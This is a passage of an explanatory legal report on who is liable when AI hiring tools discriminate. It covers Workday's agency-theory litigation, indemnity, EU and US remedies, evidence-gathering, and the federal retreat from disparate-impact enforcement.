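The last argument relies on a weak natural experiment, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and people who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected many times. Such a comparison couldn't detect a gap of several percentage points between older and younger applicants. Comparing success rates by age at the two sets of employers could, but that requires age data. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years might serve as a substitute.

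The first argument is much better. Tests of language models have found that bias differs widely between models and sometimes runs in opposite directions. If the three features work differently, a disparity in one is weak evidence of a disparity in the others. The plaintiffs could respond by bringing a separate claim for each feature. Each claim would be easier to prove but would cover fewer people.

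The point about the expert may be the most damaging to the age claim. If Workday describes the evidence correctly, nobody has yet measured whether its tools disadvantage people over 40, nearly four years after Mobley sued. The plaintiffs have not yet responded.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the collective, the collective's members would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few would, because a statistical study of a hiring system costs far more than most people could recover for one lost job. If Workday loses, the plaintiffs will still have to prove their case. No court has found that any of these tools discriminated against anyone.

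### How strong is the agency theory?

Under the July 2024 ruling, liability depends on the work the employer handed over, not on whether a person or a program does it. Workday argued that the word "agent" in the statutes only makes employers liable for what their agents do, and does not make the agents themselves liable. It relied on Miller v. Maxwell's (1993), in which the appeals court that covers California refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin found that Workday had raised this argument too late, and also rejected it on the merits because Miller was about protecting people of limited means who work under their employer's close control, which does not describe Workday.

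Chang defends the theory against a newer objection. In Loper Bright (2024) the Supreme Court stopped judges from deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, had supported Mobley's theory in a 2024 brief, and in January 2025 it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang argues that neither change matters, because Lin relied on the statute's words and on earlier court rulings. Where Congress leaves a term like "agent" undefined, courts give it the meaning that judges have developed over centuries. A standard summary of that case law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, requires four things:

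1. The employer agrees that the vendor will act for it.
2. The vendor acts on the employer's behalf.
3. The employer has the right to control the vendor's work.
4. The vendor agrees, or simply does the work.

Only the third is difficult, since an employer can't see how the software reaches a score. Chang argues that the powers employers keep, such as overriding a result, are enough even if employers rarely use them.

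The argument about Loper Bright is convincing, but it may make the plaintiffs' task harder. Lin's test depends mainly on which function the employer handed over, while the *Restatement* also requires control and describes agency as a relationship of loyalty. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and some of them must compete for the same applicants. A sceptical appeals court could decide that a company selling a standard product to all of them is a supplier and not anyone's agent.

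Chang also treats the agreement among Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence because, in Chang's view, they reached the same position independently. But the regulators finished their rules after Lin's ruling, and the lawyers wrote their latest complaint to fit it.

Workday's own position is awkward too. A spokesperson told HR Dive that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes". That helps Workday argue that employers did not delegate decisions to it, but it also supports the claim that Workday is their agent, because an agent acts under the control of the party it works for. The dispute therefore depends on whether employers really decide for themselves after seeing the software's output. Chang would treat a recommendation that recruiters almost never override like an automatic rejection.

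Under that test, the vendor's liability depends partly on how the retailer uses the product. If the AI agent turns away 1,600 people whose files nobody opens, the vendor looks like the retailer's agent. If a recruiter reads all 2,000 files and often disagrees with the score, the vendor looks more like the maker of a spreadsheet. The retailer is liable either way. A vendor worried about liability could require its customers to review rejections, and could check their override rates to see whether they do.

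Chang would not extend the theory to a developer that releases an open model which an employer sets up itself, because the developer has not agreed to do anything for that employer. A company that rents its language model to the vendor is probably also too remote, since the employer has not given it any hiring work.

Chang expects software companies to object that this liability would ruin them, and replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have operated under it for decades. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a staffing agency that discriminates affects its own candidates, while one faulty update to a popular hiring agent could create claims from applicants at thousands of employers at once. That risk is a good reason for vendors to test updates and buy insurance, but a weaker reason to exempt them from liability, because a fault on that scale also harms far more people.

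### State rules on employers and vendors

California has written the agency theory into its regulations. As Chang notes, since October 2025 the state's civil rights rules have counted anyone who does an employer's traditional work on its behalf as an agent, even if software makes some or all of the decisions. The state's Supreme Court had already held in Raines v. U.S. Healthworks (2023) that a company that screens applicants for employers can be directly liable for its own part in the process. Lin applied Raines in June 2026 when she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. An applicant suing a vendor in California therefore doesn't have to prove a case against the employer first, which is an advantage over the claim of aiding discrimination that Mobley lost in 2024.

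Since 1 October 2026, a year before its notice duties begin, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by saying that they used AI. Relying on software was never a good defence to a disparate-impact claim under federal law, so Mills seems to overstate the change in calling this the strictest rule on employer liability in any US state. The clause is still useful because applicants no longer have to argue that using AI is no defence, and it is a warning to employers who believe that the vendor takes the blame.

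### Whether a bias test helps in court

Connecticut treats bias testing as evidence in discrimination cases, as California's rules do. But the evidence only counts if a court can see it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs in May 2026. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had curated it.

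Workday tells the press that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Outsiders can't check this while the data stays private. Courts generally don't let a company rely on part of a privileged document at trial and keep the rest secret, so Workday may have to choose between using its test results in court and keeping them secret.

The retailer faces the same choice before it runs any tests. If its lawyers direct the testing, a bad result may stay confidential, but a good one is harder to use. It would be sensible to run the monthly counts and the replays of old applications as ordinary business records, and to ask lawyers for advice only on specific legal problems. A rejected applicant will then be able to obtain some unflattering numbers, but the retailer will be able to show what it did about them.

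### What an indemnity clause does

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. Suppose the retailer's contract requires the vendor to pay for any discrimination claim caused by the agent's scoring, up to $250,000, but not for claims caused by the retailer's own settings. Forty Black applicants sue over the preference for people who live near the shop. They settle for $400,000 in total, and the defence costs another $150,000. The table shows who ends up paying the $550,000.

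| Situation | Applicants receive | Vendor's final cost | Retailer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract has no indemnity, and the applicants sue the retailer | $400,000 | $0 | $550,000 |
| The vendor built in the preference for short journeys | $400,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| The retailer switched that preference on | $400,000 | $0 | $550,000 |
| The vendor built it in, but has gone bankrupt | $400,000 | $0 | $550,000 |
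| The applicants sue the vendor, under a contract that makes the retailer cover its losses | $400,000 | $0 | $550,000 |

The second column never changes because the applicants didn't sign the contract, so it can't reduce what they are legally owed. The clause is no defense to their claim. The retailer has to pay them first and then try to recover the money from the vendor, which will probably argue that the retailer's settings caused the problem. A log of who chose each criterion, and when, could be worth $250,000 here.

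The last row matters most before signing, because a vendor with strong bargaining power may offer a contract in which the customer covers the vendor's losses. A small chain of shops could then have to pay for a fault in software it had no way to inspect.

Without an indemnity clause, the retailer would probably bear the whole cost of a federal claim that the applicants brought against it alone. In Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union (1981), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives an employer no right to contribution from others who share the blame. Courts may also refuse to enforce a signed indemnity clause. In Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a property developer recover from its architect the cost of breaking laws on access for disabled people, because the developer might then have had less reason to obey them. That case concerned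 buildings, and courts may treat hiring software differently. Colorado's SB 26-189 sets its own limits on indemnity clauses, so the retailer should check its contract against that statute before relying on such a clause for its Denver shop.

These doubts weaken part of Chang's answer to the software industry. Chang argues that the law can safely hold vendors liable because they and their customers will share the cost by contract, as Workday already does with more than 10,000 customers. If courts refuse to enforce some of those clauses, the cost will stay with whichever company the applicant sued, which makes an indemnity a poor substitute for testing. Leaving the cost there may be a good thing, because a company that can pass on the whole cost of discrimination has less reason to look for it.

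### The EU: a clear claim against the employer and a weak one against the vendor

European equality law also places liability first on the employer. Three directives ban discrimination at work, one covering race, one sex, and one religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. They apply to selection criteria as well as final decisions. Indirect discrimination, the EU's equivalent of disparate impact, is unlawful unless the employer can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In Dekker (1990), the Court of Justice held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination can't depend on proof of fault. An employer that didn't know what its agent was doing can therefore be liable, much as in Connecticut.

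The directives let each country decide whether anyone other than the employer is liable, and a country may decide that no one else is. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2014 that a rejected applicant seeking compensation under the country's equality act had to claim against the employer, not the recruitment agency it had used. If the act does not cover recruitment agencies, it presumably does not cover software vendors either, which is nearly the opposite of the position in California.

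Two EU proposals that seemed likely to change this did not. One, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating a new right to compensation. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

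The new Product Liability Directive, which did become law, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant who loses a year's wages because the agent misheard her would get nothing under the directive. One who became clinically depressed could claim in principle, but would have to show that the defect caused her illness, which would be hard after a single rejection.

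The GDPR gives applicants a better way to claim against the vendor. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for financial or emotional harm caused by a breach of the regulation. A vendor that only processes data on the retailer's instructions is liable if it ignores those instructions or breaks the duties that the GDPR places on processors. If the vendor decides for itself why and how to use the data, for instance by using applicants' interviews to train its next model, it has the same responsibilities as an employer would. When both companies are responsible for the same harm, the applicant can claim the full amount from either, without having to work out whose mistake it was. The company that pays can then recover a share from the other. These rules cover only breaches of data protection law, so they don't help an applicant when an agent discriminates while handling everyone's data correctly.

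### Whether an auditor can be liable

An auditor's greatest risk comes from the client that hired it. If the retailer pays for a bias audit and the auditor uses random scores instead of real ones, the retailer can sue for breach of contract or professional negligence. It could claim back the fee and perhaps any fines it paid for having no valid audit. Audit contracts often cap such claims, so the retailer should check the auditor's cap as carefully as the vendor's.

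A rejected applicant has much less chance of holding the auditor liable. The penalties in New York City's audit law fall on the employer, even if the auditor's mistake made the audit invalid. The agency theory doesn't help her either, since the auditor doesn't reject applicants. She could try to sue for negligence, but New York's courts have limited that kind of claim since Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a case about accountants who approved a false balance sheet. Someone who didn't hire the auditor generally has to show that the auditor knew she in particular would rely on its report, and that it dealt with her in some way, but most applicants never see the audit.

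An auditor that knowingly helps an employer hide discrimination faces more legal risk than a careless one. New York's state and city human rights laws prohibit aiding and abetting discrimination, and a regulator could treat a false certificate as a deceptive business practice. Either claim would probably require evidence of much more than careless arithmetic. No court seems to have held a bias auditor liable to a job applicant yet.

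In the EU, the question of whether outside assessors are liable hardly arises for now, because vendors of employment systems assess their own products. If the Commission later requires outside assessors, courts may look to Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (2017), a case over defective breast implants brought against the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The Court of Justice left national law to determine whether such a body is liable to people harmed by a product.

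## How a harmed worker gets evidence and a remedy

A rejected applicant who suspects that an AI agent treated her unlawfully has to confirm that the employer used one, get the data, prove her case and persuade a court or regulator to order a useful remedy. Very few people have reached the last step. Suppose the retailer's agent rejected a Black applicant because she lives far from the shop. She may have a good case, but she has seen only a rejection email.

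### Finding out that software made the decision

In the best-known US settlement over automated rejection, an applicant discovered the age filter herself. iTutorGroup, which hired US-based tutors to teach English online to students in China, had set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The applicant was rejected immediately when she applied with her real date of birth. She reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC sued in 2022 over more than 200 rejected applicants. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

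A single line of code could have done what the EEOC described, although this is often called the first AI hiring settlement. A fixed age cutoff gives the same result every time, so one repeat application exposed it. A repeat application would probably not expose the preference that the retailer's agent gives to people who live nearby. Living nearby adds about six points, which changes the result only for someone whose score is near the cutoff, and the score can vary between runs anyway.

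Notice laws help more, where employers obey them. Vendors' own publications can help too. Arshon Harper is suing Sirius XM over its use of the hiring platform iCIMS. His lawyers attached three iCIMS documents when they answered a motion to end his case early, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor. One of them covers how the product supports compliance with New York City's audit law. That law gives Harper no rights because he lives in Detroit, but it had prompted iCIMS to describe its software in public.

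### Getting the score: Kistler v. Eightfold

US courts make employers hand over records only once a lawsuit is under way, and judges dismiss lawsuits that lack enough facts to be plausible. An applicant may therefore need information from the records before a court will order the employer to release them. In Europe, she can request her data under the GDPR before suing. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are testing in court whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives US applicants a similar right.

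Job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a vendor whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and the case has since moved to federal court. According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, they allege that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone read their applications.

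The plaintiffs argue that these scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers employment background checks as well as credit files. If they are right, an employer has to:

1. tell the applicant in a separate document that it will get a report, and obtain her written permission;
2. send her a copy before rejecting her because of it;
3. give her time to respond, and then tell her about the final decision.

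If an applicant disputes the report, the company that made it must investigate, usually within 30 days. If the agent misheard her answer about weekend work, she would see "cannot work at weekends" in the report while the job was still open. An agent that rejects people within minutes would break the second rule every time.

The Act defines a consumer report broadly enough to include information about an applicant's "personal characteristics" that an employer uses to decide whether to hire her. The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold asked the court in April 2026 to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it only makes software that employers use internally to analyse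 information applicants provide.

Whether the Act applies may depend largely on where the data came from. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege Eightfold used data scraped from online sources, including social media profiles. Eightfold denies scraping social media. A vendor that adds outside information to an application looks much like a background-check company, while one that only reads the résumé has a better defence. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that the Act can cover algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025. No ruling on Eightfold's motion has appeared in public reports.

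Even after a win, the Act would let a reporting agency leave out "risk scores or predictors" when an applicant asks for her file. She might see the facts behind her score but not the score itself, unless the employer sends her the full report before rejecting her.

### When a mistake is not illegal

Even if the misheard applicant gets her record and can prove the error, in most of the US that alone doesn't entitle her to a remedy. Employers may generally reject or dismiss people for bad reasons, including false ones, unless the law forbids the reason. The sales assistant who lost shifts over a wrongly recorded absence is in the same position unless a union contract protects her. Credit reporting law is one of the few US laws that treat inaccuracy itself as a wrong. Most European countries require an employer to justify a dismissal, so a dismissed worker there can challenge the facts directly,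 though a rejected applicant usually can't.

US public employees have a further protection because the Constitution requires fair procedures before the government takes away a secure job. Houston's school district used secret software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results and could dismiss those with low ratings. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' case go to trial because they had no way to check whether their scores were right. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

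Disability law also offers a route that needs no group statistics. D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman, had worked for the software company Intuit for more than five tax seasons when she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, an account by her lawyers, alleges that she had to take an automated HireVue video interview whose transcription handled her accent badly. Many of the questions had no subtitles. She had asked for human-made captions, according to HR Dive. Intuit turned her down, then sent her feedback advising her to "practice active listening".

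The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) took D.K.'s case to the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency in March 2025. Part of it alleges disparate impact by race and disability, and proving that requires evidence about other applicants. But the Americans with Disabilities Act also forbids a test that screens out one disabled person without good reason, and requires reasonable adjustments. D.K. needs only her own request, the company's reply and the interview recording for those claims. HireVue's chief executive has said that Intuit didn't use an AI assessment in her interview, so whether AI assessed her is in dispute. Neither agency appears to have published a decision.

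### Showing a group disparity

The applicant who lives far from the shop needs group figures. With a year of the retailer's records, an expert could calculate in an afternoon that the agent advanced 23% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants. That gap is about 4.6 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. Without the records, her only evidence is her own rejection. Even getting the records may not be enough, since the data in Mobley v. Workday contains no ages.

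Harper's case against Sirius XM shows how much an applicant can allege without records. According to Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026), he applied for roughly 150 jobs and got none, and he says that iCIMS scores people on schools, home zip codes and work histories that can stand in for race. Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* adds his claim that the system learned from past hiring decisions and repeated their biases. Software can plausibly discriminate in these ways, as the retailer's preference for nearby applicants illustrates, but his allegations are not evidence that iCIMS did.

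Harper filed the complaint himself in August 2025, has since hired lawyers, and wants to represent other applicants too. In January 2026 Sirius XM asked for judgment on the written claims alone, and both sides had finished arguing that request by 12 March. Metz Lewis still described the case as in its early stages in August, and the court has made no findings.

Since 1966, employers with at least 100 staff have had to report their workforce by sex, race and job category to the federal government each year. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency argues that the reports are a burden and may encourage discrimination. The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they can help identify employers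 that may deserve a closer look.

### The three stages of a US disparate-impact case

The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), and Congress added the current burden of proof to Title VII in 1991. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion interpreting the same law very differently. The second column below gives the statute's rule, and the third gives the department's interpretation as stated in its announcement.

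| Stage | Title VII | Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The applicant | Proves that a particular practice causes a disparity | The same, with emphasis on direct cause |
| 2. The employer | Proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Only has to show that it is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose |
| 3. The applicant | Can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt | Must identify an equally effective, less harmful alternative |

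At the first stage, an applicant usually has to identify which part of the process caused the harm. Under Title VII, she can instead challenge the whole process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. This exception could help her when an agent combines hundreds of details into one score. The retailer's logs record the points for distance, so in that case she would probably have to challenge the distance criterion.

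The two readings differ most at the second stage. Under the statute, the retailer would have to prove that people who live nearby are more punctual, for instance by comparing how often staff who live near and far are late. If staff who live ten miles away are late for 3% of shifts and those who live nearby for 2.5%, the retailer will have trouble showing that the preference is necessary. On the Justice Department's reading, the theory about punctuality might be enough without such evidence.

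If the retailer did prove its point, the applicant could propose an alternative at the third stage. For example, the agent could ask applicants whether they can reliably reach the shop by opening time, which is what the retailer cares about.

Courts have applied the second stage strictly to cutoff scores. Chicago gave a written exam to firefighter applicants in 1995 and at first hired only from those who scored at least 89 out of 100. The city accepted that this cutoff had a much harsher effect on Black applicants, and a judge found that the city had failed to justify it. About 16 years after the exam, the applicants in Lewis v. Chicago won more than 100 jobs and tens of millions of dollars. An employer that can't explain why its agent's cutoff is 60 rather than 55 is in a similarly weak position.

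### What Executive Order 14281 changed

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. The order aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. On 4 June 2026, it issued an enforcement plan that formally prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to the National Law Review.

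In its opinion five days later, the Justice Department called the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the department reasoned that employers afraid of being sued over unequal results will choose people by race to even them out. That worry is reasonable where picking people by group is the only way to close a gap. It applies poorly to the retailer's case, since dropping the preference for short journeys would narrow the gap without anyone considering race.

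The EEOC is also repealing its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule and detailed advice on validating tests. Ogletree Deakins reported a planned effective date of January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Repeal would remove a familiar standard but would not change the duty in Title VII.

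Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* notes that private class actions remain as viable as before. Crowell & Moring expects employers to make the opinion's arguments in court, so a judge could still adopt them.

The order removes the EEOC from cases like the retailer's, where nobody intended to discriminate and the evidence is costly to get. The EEOC could demand an employer's records before suing, which a private applicant can't do. Former agency officials quoted in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring. The order wouldn't have prevented the iTutorGroup case, because rejecting people for being over 55 is intentional discrimination.

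States can do some of this work. New York and New Jersey strengthened their disparate-impact rules in December 2025. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria, a vendor whose Emotify test asks applicants to match faces to emotions. The ACLU says the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism. But the executive order also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's earlier AI law. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* describes this as the department's first intervention in a case about a state AI law.

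### The shifted burden in the EU

Under EU equality law, the claimant must first present facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none or, if the discrimination is indirect, justify the practice. The claimant never has to suggest an alternative to the practice, though a court may ask about one when it decides whether the practice was necessary.

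She can also use the employer's refusal to disclose information as evidence. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice to a German company that didn't dispute her qualifications but never interviewed her. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An older ruling, Danfoss (1989), goes further on pay. If employees couldn't tell how their employer set pay supplements, women only had to show that they earned less on average, and the employer then had to prove that its system was fair.

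Danfoss is about as close as existing case law comes to a rule for opaque software. It still requires the worker to compare group averages, and many European employers hold no data on ethnicity. The race directive helps a little because it covers practices that "would put" a group at a particular disadvantage, so an applicant without full statistics can argue from how a criterion works.

Italian unions successfully used equality law against the delivery company Deliveroo, which ranked riders on reliability and let those at the top book shifts first. Riders lost ranking if they missed a booked shift or cancelled late, even if they were ill or on strike. A court in Bologna found this discriminatory in December 2020 and ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000. The unions could sue without finding a harmed rider willing to bring the case, which removes one of the biggest obstacles for a single worker.

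### Who is allowed to sue

| Law | Can the applicant or worker sue? | Public enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, and federal age and disability law | Yes, after complaining to the EEOC | EEOC |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Yes | Federal consumer agencies and states |
| California and Illinois civil rights laws | Yes, after complaining to the state agency | State civil rights agency |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Not expressly, but other claims remain open | City consumer department |
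| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, SB 5 (notices) | No | Attorney general |
| California, SB 947 | No | Labor Commissioner or public prosecutor |
| EU AI Act | Not under the Act itself; anyone can complain to the regulator | National regulators |
| GDPR and EU equality law | Yes | Data protection authorities; equality bodies in some countries |

In the US, people can't sue to enforce most of the newer rights to information, although they can sue for money under older laws. If the retailer ignores its duty to explain a rejection in Denver, the applicant can complain to Colorado's attorney general but can't sue over the missing explanation herself. She can sue for discrimination, but she may not have the explanation that would have supported her case. Credit reporting law provides both a right to information and a right to sue for money, so a win for Kistler would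 matter to people who never join her lawsuit.

Legislators have a good reason to bar private lawsuits over notice rules, because a company might otherwise have to pay a large sum for a badly worded form. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for a wilful breach, even if the person lost nothing. If the Act covered the retailer's agent and the retailer knowingly skipped the required steps for all 1,600 applicants rejected in one year, it would owe between $160,000 and $1.6 million.

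Public enforcers can choose serious cases, but they bring very few. Littler (2026) counts about 97 substantive lawsuits by the EEOC in the year to September 2026, and the agency received more than 88,000 complaints in 2024. Colorado could let applicants ask a court for the explanation and their legal costs, but not damages. That could reduce the problem without inviting lawsuits over wording.

Even people with the right to sue face two further obstacles. They must file a complaint with the EEOC within 180 days of the decision, or 300 in most states, and an applicant may learn about the software only after the deadline. Many employers also require staff, and sometimes applicants, to agree to private arbitration and give up class actions. Those agreements don't prevent the EEOC from suing, so its withdrawal most hurts the people bound by them.

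### What people have obtained

| Case | Money | Another chance | Change to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup (2023) | $365,000 for more than 200 people | Invitation to reapply if US hiring resumed | No more rejections by age |
| Houston teachers (2017) | $237,000 in legal fees | None | No dismissals over scores teachers can't verify |
| Deliveroo, Bologna (2020) | €50,000, to the unions | None | Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking |
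| Lewis v. Chicago (a written exam) | Tens of millions of dollars | More than 100 jobs | The city had to abandon the cutoff |
| Kistler, Harper and D.K. | Nothing so far | Nothing so far | Nothing so far |

None of the successful cases in the table involved a language model. The iTutorGroup payment averaged less than $1,825 per applicant, and the company had stopped hiring tutors in the US, so the invitation to reapply was worth little.

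Applicants may also recover less money in disparate-impact cases than they expect. Under Title VII, courts can award lost wages or a job and issue other orders in these cases, but they can't award damages for distress or punitive damages. Those require intentional discrimination, and Title VII caps them at $300,000 per person even for the largest employers. Harper seeks both distress and punitive damages, so much of what he wants depends on proving intent, which is much harder with software. He also sues under Section 1981, an older race discrimination law that doesn't cap damages but covers only intentional acts.

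The retailer's case shows how small the sums can be. If the agent had advanced Black applicants at the white rate, about 67 more would have seen a store manager. Suppose managers hire one in four of the people they see, and each lost job was worth $6,000 after subtracting what the person earned elsewhere. The total is

67 × 0.25 × $6,000 ≈ $100,000.

Nobody can tell which of the 680 rejected Black applicants would have got those jobs, so a court might divide the money among them all, giving each about $147. The expert's fee could easily exceed the total award. Lawyers take such cases because the losing employer usually pays their fees, and because an order to drop the preference for short journeys would help every later applicant.

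A person who needs the job would gain more from quick reconsideration, which courts are badly suited to provide. In July 2026, Meta employees asked a judge to stop layoffs at the company. They said that AI tools had scored their productivity while they were on protected leave and that Meta had used the scores to choose whom to lay off. The judge saw "serious questions" but refused to block the layoffs (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). US courts seldom stop a dismissal in advance, because an employer can usually pay lost wages later. For most workers, the only realistic chance of getting the job itself is an internal review within days of the decision.
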